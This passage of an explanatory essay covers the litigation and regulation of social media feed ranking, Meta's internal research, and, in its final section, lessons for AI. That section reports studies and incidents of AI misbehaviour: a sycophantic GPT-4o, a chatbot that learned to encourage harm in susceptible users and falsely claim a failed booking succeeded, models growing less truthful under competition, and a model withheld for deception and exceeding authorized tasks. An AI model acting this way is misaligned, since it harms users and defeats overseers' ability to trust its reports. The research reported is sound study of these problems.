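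The states now have a financial reason to extend the settlement's rules to the other companies, through lawsuits or legislation. Doing so would reduce the competitive pressure that both Harris and the New Mexico judge saw as an obstacle. If the states fail, Meta's two-hour limit will expire after five years, and until then teenagers who reach it can switch to TikTok, much as the adults who left Instagram in the 2020 trial moved to other apps.

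### Later trials and the school districts

The settlement did not end claims by individuals or school districts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described the trial Meta and Snap faced in October 2026 as only the second involving individual plaintiffs who allege that the companies deliberately made their platforms addictive. Like the first, it was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar cases are worth.

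Meta settled during jury selection for a Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap then settled with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial without a verdict (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The first two trials of this kind have therefore produced only one verdict, which is under appeal.

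More than 1,000 school districts have also sued, arguing that they have to deal with the consequences of compulsive use. Meta, TikTok and YouTube were among the companies that settled a test case with Breathitt County in Kentucky, according to NE Herald's *Meta, TikTok and YouTube to pay millions*. The settlement was about $27 million, slightly more than the district's annual budget of roughly $25 million. If 1,000 districts received the same amount, the total would be $27 billion, more than Meta's maximum payment to the states. This is only an illustration, because districts vary enormously in size and other judges or juries may reject their claims.

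Settlements compensate plaintiffs sooner, but they don't resolve the main legal question, which is how far the distinction between design and content extends. That will remain uncertain until appeals courts rule on verdicts like the one in Los Angeles.

### Laws that regulate ranking

New York and California regulate feed ranking directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The act defines this as a feed that selects or orders posts using information associated with the user or the user's device. It makes exceptions, including one for posts from accounts the user has asked to see, so a chronological feed remains legal. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the act takes effect 180 days after the rules are finalized.

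The law restricts the use of personal data in ranking more than it restricts optimizing for engagement. A platform could apparently still put the posts with the most likes overall at the top of a teenager's feed. That optimization would be much cruder, because the software could no longer learn what keeps each teenager watching.

California's SB 976, from September 2024, has a similar rule about feeds. The rule initially applies only to users a platform knows are minors. From January 1, 2027, platforms must also take steps to determine which users are minors. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rules in general, reasoning that some personalized feeds may be expressive and others not, so courts would have to examine them case by case. Meta,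 Google and TikTok then filed their own challenges.

The same court did block California's requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it restricted speech. The New Mexico judge thought like counts were among the features least connected with content and ordered Meta to hide them. The 47-state settlement avoids the speech problem because Meta agreed to the change. In a settlement, a company can accept restrictions that a legislature might be unable to impose, which is one advantage of lawsuits over laws in the United States.

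### Laws that regulate time, age and risk

A Virginia law that was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each platform by default, though a parent can change the limit. NetChoice sued, and in February 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement while the case continued. A time limit raises a constitutional problem because it applies to everything on a platform, including news and political debate that teenagers have a right to see. Virginia also joined the settlement with Meta, so its teenagers should get a two-hour limit on Instagram and Facebook even if the state loses in court.

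Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts since December 2025, and platforms that break the rule risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. So far, many Australian children under 16 have kept their accounts. Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, challenged the law in the country's High Court. In late 2025, Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for similar age limits of 15 and 16, respectively. Such a law, if it works, keeps children off the feed but doesn't require platforms to change it for everyone else.

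The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the recommender and introduce effective breaks. PPC Land reports that the Commission then issued preliminary findings against Meta, in April about children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook, and on July 10 about addictive design. Companies can respond to preliminary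 findings before the Commission decides whether they broke the law.

The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would deal with addictive design more directly. It could apply to smaller platforms, which the Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk do not cover.

### Which measures change what the software optimizes

These measures affect ranking to very different degrees.

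| Measure | Example | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalized feeds | New York, California | Ends personalized ranking for minors without consent |
| Optional feed without personalization | 47-state settlement, EU | Replaces ranking for those who choose it |
| Ban on particular recommendations | New Mexico | Excludes some results; same objective |
| Time limits and night blocks | 47-state settlement, New Mexico, Virginia | None directly |
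| Minimum age | Australia | None for those who remain |
| Duty to reduce risk | EU | Could require a new objective |
| Damages | Los Angeles | Leaves the company to decide |

A time limit can still change a company's incentives. Suppose, for illustration, that a teenager would spend three hours a day on Instagram with the current feed and four with a more compelling one. The more compelling feed would add an hour of use without a limit, but none under a strict two-hour limit, because the teenager would reach the limit with either feed. Meta would therefore have less reason, based on its A/B tests, to make the feed more compelling for its heaviest teenage users. But it could still gain time from a teenager who spends only half an hour a day on the app, and advertising gives it a reason to increase engagement within the two hours.

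In principle, damages could have a larger effect. A company that expects to pay for each person it harms has a reason to look for a less harmful objective, and no judge has to design one. This resembles Romer's proposal to tax digital advertising. The settlement with the states does not create this incentive, because the guaranteed payments stay the same whether teenagers' lives get better or worse, and the additional $5 billion depends on what other companies do.

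The laws that go furthest in changing ranking would mostly replace it with something simpler, such as a chronological feed. The 2020 trial on Facebook showed that chronological feeds have drawbacks, and their effect on teenagers' well-being is still unknown.

The European duty to reduce risk is the most likely of these measures to produce a better objective instead of just removing personalization. To enforce it, the Commission will need a way to judge whether a new recommender is less harmful than the old one. Time spent on the app at night would be easy to audit, but a company could reduce it without improving the feed during the day.

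## How long recognition and action took

Engagement-based ranking is more than a decade old, while most of the laws, verdicts and settlements date from 2023 or later. How slow that response was depends on four dates: when the ranking became widespread, when people inside the companies had evidence of harm, when the public learned of it, and when binding action followed.

Each date is debatable. The table gives two candidates for each of the first three dates and shows the difference in calendar years between each candidate and three binding measures: the duties that the European Union's Digital Services Act has imposed on the largest platforms since August 2023, Australia's minimum age for accounts (December 2025), and Meta's settlement with 47 American states (August 2026).

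| Clock | Starting point | EU duties | Australian age limit | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking widespread | YouTube adds watch time, 2012 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Ranking widespread | Twitter and Instagram start ranking, 2016 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Insiders have evidence | Zuckerberg receives research on problematic use, 2019 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Insiders have evidence | Meta's deactivation study, 2020 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
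| Public learns | Facebook discusses possible harm, December 2017 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Public learns | Frances Haugen's leak, September 2021 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Depending on the interval they choose, a critic can say that society took 14 years to act, and a defender of the platforms can say it took two. The longer intervals show how long people used these feeds without protection. The shorter ones better measure how quickly institutions respond once they know about a problem.

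Facebook publicly raised the question of harm before most of the internal research that later caused a scandal. Its *Hard Questions* (2017) discussed whether social media is bad for people and concluded that it depends on how they use it. The public therefore knew early that there was a question, but learned only in 2021 what the company's own staff had found.

The end date is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as action. China acted before the EU, with rules from March 2022 that require platforms to let users turn off personalized recommendations. But none of the three measures in the table has yet made a platform change what its default feed optimizes. If action means such a change, the last interval has not ended.

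### What Meta's staff knew

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal the internal documents that it began reporting on in September 2021. Some were about the 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, and others were about teenagers. According to a March 2020 presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that most girls with body image problems said Instagram either helped or made no difference. Both findings are based on girls' own beliefs about what caused their feelings, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

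Lawsuits produced more evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a 2019 email to Zuckerberg with statistics on problematic use, meaning use that people feel unable to control and think is damaging their lives. An internal presentation from the same year described addiction as common on Instagram, especially among older teenage girls. Yet in 2021 two senior Meta executives told Congress that they did not consider the company's products addictive. The judge ruled that a jury could reasonably find such statements false, but did not decide whether they were. Meta settled before the jury could decide.

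According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*, a company researcher wrote of growing scientific evidence that Facebook's average effect on well-being was slightly negative. Some of that evidence was already public by February 2019, when Allcott and Gentzkow's first deactivation trial was in the news. But outsiders could not find out how many users told Meta they were struggling, or which remedies the company had considered and rejected.

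One such remedy was a reminder to take a break from Instagram. A former Meta data scientist told a jury that the company rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its core metrics, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. The refusal may not have served the company's long-term interests. In a 2023 Instagram presentation that the court cites, 56% of surveyed teenagers found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.

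Arturo Béjar, who later tested Instagram's safety tools with outside researchers, worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021, he wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives about harm to teenagers, and he went public two years later. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports his testimony that the company almost always chose growth over safety. He compared optional safety settings to an air bag that drivers must switch on each time they get into the car. Under cross-examination, he said his colleagues were capable and that none of the risks he had worked on had been solved. Meta's lawyer seemed to want the jury to conclude that the problems are hard, which is compatible with Béjar's complaint that executives gave them too little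 priority.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company never published the result. It became public in November 2025, when lawyers for school districts filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that draws on internal documents.

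According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the lawyers allege that Meta called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would look like tobacco companies keeping quiet about what they knew.

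Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said Mercury was a pilot for a larger study and was meant to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expected to. He said Meta stopped because the pilot failed to do this. In his view, the study showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

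Expectation effects are a real problem in the published deactivation trials too, but a company can publish a flawed study and explain its flaws. However, Meta joined the much larger trial that autumn, whose results it could not block, so it was not avoiding the question altogether.

By the time Mercury's result came out, it added little to what published trials had shown about Facebook's average effect. The more serious allegation is that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's statement may have been literally true, since Mercury did not specifically study teenage girls. But Meta's ignorance was partly its own choice if it had stopped trying to improve its measurements.

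Leaks may make companies more secretive. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because the public would misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). In the same trial, a former researcher accused Meta of suppressing and interfering with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

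### Why it took so long

Independent researchers need data that the platforms own. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-sharing programme in which academics waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After producing several papers, they discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta is currently giving four research teams data on teenagers, but the teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, which makes it very hard to study the effects of ranking.

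Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suspect a double standard. Meta's researchers once accepted p-values of up to 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improves well-being. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. In the 2020 deactivation trial, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Trump with a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers did not count this as significant because a correction for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076. The correction was good practice, so the problem is the looser standard for benefits.

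Studies also take years, while the products they examine change in months. Allcott and colleagues ran the large deactivation trial in autumn 2020 but did not release the results on users' emotional state until April 2025. By then, Facebook had stopped counting angry reactions, demoted political posts and then restored many of them.

Small effects spread over many people are hard to detect. In that trial, leaving Facebook produced an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations. A study needs about 8,700 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result for an effect that small. For an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, it would need only about 650. Few universities can pay thousands of people to leave a platform, but the platforms can experiment on millions of users at little expense.

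Immunity under Section 230 delayed public knowledge as well as liability. A case dismissed under Section 230 usually never reaches discovery, when companies must hand over internal documents. The public learned about Mercury because the school districts' case reached discovery. Section 230 also narrowed the states' claims about unfair design to three kinds of feature, none of which was ranking: those that alter people's appearance, those related to limiting time, and Instagram's multiple accounts.

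The companies also spent heavily on politics. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That July, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives never voted on it before the session ended. Besides the lobbying, the bill faced opposition from civil liberties groups, which saw it as a threat to free speech. The school districts' lawyers allege that TikTok also gained influence over the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, by sponsoring it. They say TikTok officials boasted internally that the group would "do whatever we want."

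### Speeding up the science

Research on new media tends to start from scratch with each new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes this cycle in four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. Scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they ask the same basic questions again. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

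Orben also discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This resembles what Harris calls entanglement, but it can happen without anyone resisting repair.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) describes a feedback loop involving technology companies. According to a University of Cambridge summary of the paper, companies underfund safety research and leave it to academics who lack money and data. The academics can't produce strong causal evidence in time, which makes it harder for governments to regulate, so the companies have little reason to fund the research.

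They propose several ways to break the loop:

- Public registries would let people report harms, as drivers already do with vehicle crashes.
- Researchers would test possible remedies while they are still investigating the harm, instead of waiting for proof.
- Panels of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence is enough to begin such tests. They would ask for less if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety testing.

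The last proposal would reduce the advantage a company gains from withholding data. It is less drastic than it may sound, because it lowers the standard for testing a remedy, not for imposing one on everybody. Registries could reveal problems early, but they are riskier because people report what they already fear, and the reports can't show how common a harm is or what caused it.

### Cigarettes and leaded petrol

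Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds reviewed the evidence internally in 1953. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link from 1954 onwards. The US Surgeon General confirmed it in 1964, warning labels became mandatory in 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. The companies reached their main settlement with US states in 1998, 48 years after the first large studies.

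Action on leaded petrol took even longer. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and in 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. Sales stopped for a time, but in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. For decades afterwards, the industry funded most of that research. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 72 years after the deaths.

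Five years from Haugen's leak to a settlement with 47 states is fast by comparison. Lawyers and regulators had the tobacco cases to learn from, but the evidence they acted on was weaker. Heavy smokers were many times more likely than non-smokers to die of lung cancer, while the average effects of social media are small and researchers still dispute them. Feeds also change much faster than cigarettes did, so a rule written for Facebook as it was in 2018 might not fit it in 2026.

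### The case for waiting

The delay may have been reasonable caution. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but young people remained as aggressive as before. In *Technopanics*, Thierer (2013) warns that appeals to fear about the internet often lead to regulation before anyone has shown harm.

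*From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) also discusses persistent weaknesses in current research. Acting early could have backfired. The 2020 trials suggest that if Congress had banned ranked feeds in 2018 to reduce political polarization, people would have seen more untrustworthy content with no measurable drop in polarization, at least in the first three months.

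The record of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks, however. Orben points out that evidence did not settle the earlier panics. People moved on to newer worries, so the lack of fear about radio today doesn't prove that the earlier fears were wrong. The list also includes only media. In 1926, a committee that was similarly cautious about the evidence wrongly let leaded petrol back on sale.

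The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence someone should wait for before acting. A ban on accounts for everyone under 16 could cut some isolated teenagers off from their friends, so it is reasonable to want strong evidence first. A break reminder that is on by default would inconvenience teenagers very little, and Meta could have tested it within weeks and turned it off if it did no good.

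## What the episode does and does not show about more capable AI

In a 2022 post, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris discussed how much depends on whether AI becomes dangerous suddenly or gradually. If it happens gradually, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. He thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's newsfeed optimized for clicks in a way that made people somewhat unhappy, and that they knew this largely from using it. He expected people who used slightly misaligned AI every day to notice its faults in the same way.

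A commenter replied that companies would respond to these complaints, and that this was the problem, because they would change their metrics to fix the faults customers could see and leave the rest. An echo chamber looks fine to the person inside it, but outsiders can see it and complain, so the worst faults would be those that nobody notices or traces to the feed. Companies would keep adjusting a system until its problems stopped being visible. The commenter thought AI developers were already doing this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and so can reward it for hiding mistakes as well as for avoiding them.

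The history of feeds bears out part of each argument. People noticed the faults, and companies fixed some that annoyed users, such as the clickbait that led YouTube to count watch time. But visibility explains less than the commenter suggested. Few users could have known that Facebook gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like, yet its data scientists found the damage and the company eventually removed the weight. Many people could tell that they had trouble putting their phones down, and platforms offered them reminders that they could snooze. Facebook's staff also knew what long reshare chains did, but Zuckerberg declined to extend the repair. Whether a fix would reduce engagement seems to have mattered at least as much as whether anyone could see the fault.

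The claim about faults that nobody notices is hard to test, because any known example has already been noticed. The closest cases are faults that routine tests missed, such as the loss of activity that Facebook found only two years after removing its quality signals. Faults can evidently stay hidden from ordinary measurement for a long time, but people can find some of them by measuring for longer.

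### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of what people want from advanced AI is easier to define than a good feed. Another participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out that "don't do something nearly all humans really dislike" is a clearer standard than one for a healthy public debate. The New Mexico judge refused to restrict Meta's algorithms partly because nobody had given him a measurable standard, but people can object to an AI agent that empties their bank account without having a theory of public debate. This clarity is encouraging for preventing flagrant misbehaviour, but much less so for preventing gradual harms.

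A feed's ranking model also doesn't reason about the people who oversee it, whereas a language model can reason about who will judge its answer and what that person wants to see. So the fact that companies can easily control their feeds is weak evidence that they could control more capable systems. Developers can at least read what a language model writes as it works through a problem, but this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

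Language models can learn about people's values from ordinary language, an advantage that Vendrov and Nixon hoped for in 2019. Someone can tell a chatbot that they want honest criticism of their novel, and the chatbot can represent that wish much better than a record of clicks could. Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. But a model that can describe what users would endorse won't necessarily act on it if training rewards something else.

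People can leave a feed, though they may miss their friends. A chatbot is easier to leave in that respect, because users don't have friends on it and a competitor's product does much the same job. Leaving is harder for a company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI and dismissed the people who used to do the work. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects cannot leave it, because they were never its user.

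A feed selects posts that already exist, whereas AI "increasingly acts on our behalf," according to the German broadcaster DW. A company can reverse a bad ranking rule overnight, but it may not be able to recover a payment or a deleted database. But an agent's actions are often easier to trace than a feed's effects. A customer can show that an agent booked the wrong flight, while nobody can link a teenager's low mood to one ranked post. That should make it easier to test agents and establish legal liability.

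AI is also improving much faster than feeds did. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would grow about fifteenfold in the 14 months Facebook took to stop counting angry reactions, and about a hundredfold in two years, the shortest interval between public knowledge of harm and binding rules on feeds. The trend may not last, and longer time horizons don't translate directly into greater danger. But if the response to AI were as slow as the response to feeds, it would probably apply to systems that developers had already replaced.

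### The flattering chatbot

Chatbots trained on their users' approval fall somewhere between feeds and the more capable systems that worry people. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its written guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests checked for it.

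The other tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". Facebook had likewise let engagement figures outweigh the concerns of its staff.

OpenAI corrected the problem much faster than Facebook made any comparable repair. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. One reason for the speed may be that a single absurd reply is easy to recognize and share, whereas researchers have to compare thousands of posts to show that a feed favours outrage. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.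 He also quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company said that "we focused too much on short-term feedback."

This supports Shlegeris's expectation that people will notice misaligned AI, at least when the fault is obvious. It doesn't rule out the commenter's objection, because users might have liked the update and never complained if it had made GPT-4o only slightly more flattering. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches based on testers' judgment even when A/B tests look good. That promise addresses the weakness in its process more directly than the rollback did.

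### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such training can do when nobody intervenes. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had trained to be safe, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them gave better ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice.

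An invented example shows why training finds this strategy. The table gives the chance of a thumbs-up.

| What the chatbot does | Susceptible users (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would be disastrous, and any A/B test would show it, but encouraging only the susceptible users gets the highest approval and so would look like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect only two to be with susceptible users.

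In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and its booking tool failed. Users rated it badly if it admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming success and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Filtering out the fault that the second model recognized had led to one that it missed, which is close to what the commenter predicted in 2022.

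Adding safety examples also did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests often failed to detect a problem.

The results also suggest that feeds can do harm without a long-horizon objective. The therapist chatbot learned to target susceptible users from ratings of single replies. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful. So limiting a system to optimizing immediate approval would remove much of the incentive to change people's tastes, but it wouldn't stop the system from exploiting weaknesses they already have.

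The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training can find these strategies, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward them. It supports the warning drawn from recommender feeds mainly because training produced the targeting even when very few users were susceptible.

Competition for an audience can also make models less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages and the audience's reasons. The table compares the trained models with the originals.

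| Task | Model | Contests won against original | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models were told to be truthful, yet false or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. In their summary, El and Zou highlight the largest increase, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This meant that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. Some of these errors were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source said at least 78.

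The other model's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so the trade-off between truth and popularity isn't inevitable. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, which suggests some of the change may be a side effect of retraining. The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. In a check of Llama's sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version 520 times out of 925.

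### What users rated well

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a person by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed people's stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told the person how many hours to wait before sending them.

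Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 conversations were severe (a rate chosen only for illustration), there would be more than 400,000 severe cases a week.

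The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, such as by sending a message it had written and regretting it. Ratings stayed above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief, since most of these people still held the belief and had no reason to complain.

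Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm they recognize but not for harm they don't. This is the best evidence from real conversations for the commenter's argument, but the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The classifiers may also have flagged some harmless conversations, since a person who asks for help with a breakup message may be glad to get it.

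Risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the models got worse, because people became more willing to confide in them, or because different people were giving ratings.

Developers can train on signals other than raw ratings. Anthropic, for example, uses a preference model that scores replies for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The preference model neither favored such replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. This is better than a feed that ranks by engagement alone, but it suggests that developers would have to target the problem directly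 to reduce it.

### A release that OpenAI held back

The most hopeful recent evidence is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

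In 2025 OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts. It later delayed a launch, despite fierce competition, because it had found a fault. By November 2026 it was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Facebook, by contrast, replaced one of its fixes with a weaker version because people were opening the app less often.

However, customers dislike models that deceive or exceed their instructions, so even a company that cared only about revenue might have held such a model back. A stronger test would be whether a company holds back a model that users love but that internal research shows is making them more dependent or less well informed. Facebook put engagement first in that kind of case.

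OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). If the company fixed the cause of the deception, this is a better outcome than almost any repair to a feed. If it only trained the model until the tests stopped detecting deception, the fault may now be harder to see. Good test results would fit both possibilities, so outsiders need to know what OpenAI changed as well as how the new model scored.

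### Gradual disempowerment or normal technology

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use feeds as a precedent for a much larger loss of control. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did what its owner asked. People would then have less power to correct those institutions.

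Kulveit and colleagues discuss feeds in their argument about culture. In recent decades, they write, society has "slowly and painfully" become aware of risks such as social media addiction. They call this kind of awareness a cultural antibody, and they expect AI to create new risks faster than people can develop antibodies to them. They also say that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content increasingly addictive, and that AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently.

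The history of feeds supports the first point well. The second is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Platforms have certainly increased the time people spend on them, but researchers have rarely been able to distinguish addiction from enjoyment.

Feeds are a poor example of the main mechanism, though, because they still depend on people. Advertisers pay Meta to reach people who might buy something. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time because viewers could go elsewhere. Jurors, elected attorneys general and legislators imposed limits on Meta. If AI made companies and governments less dependent on ordinary people, these pressures would weaken, so the eventual correction of feeds is little comfort to someone who expects that change. The harm feeds have done is also little evidence that the change will happen.

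Noticing the problem might also not be enough to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that profits from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps it replace more people. The tobacco industry did something similar for decades. Meta's spending on lobbying is a milder example, and it did not prevent the settlement with 47 states.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, describes a related one in which AI slowly weakens economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. Feeds may be somewhat more relevant to that scenario because critics accuse them of weakening journalism and public debate, which societies rely on to notice and correct other problems.

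Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. In a podcast interview quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power depends on both the AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control." A very capable model can do little harm if nobody gives it access to a bank's payments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through organizations, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt. In Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn of the downsides of extraordinary measures and argue that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking.

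Feeds partly fit this view. Courts and legislatures could limit how long teenagers use Instagram without understanding its ranking model. But Narayanan also believes engineers have very little control over the effects of their ranking systems. The two positions are compatible, since people can decide where to use a technology without being able to predict what it will do there. Still, the history of feeds suggests that control over the environment may not help much until people understand what they need to control.

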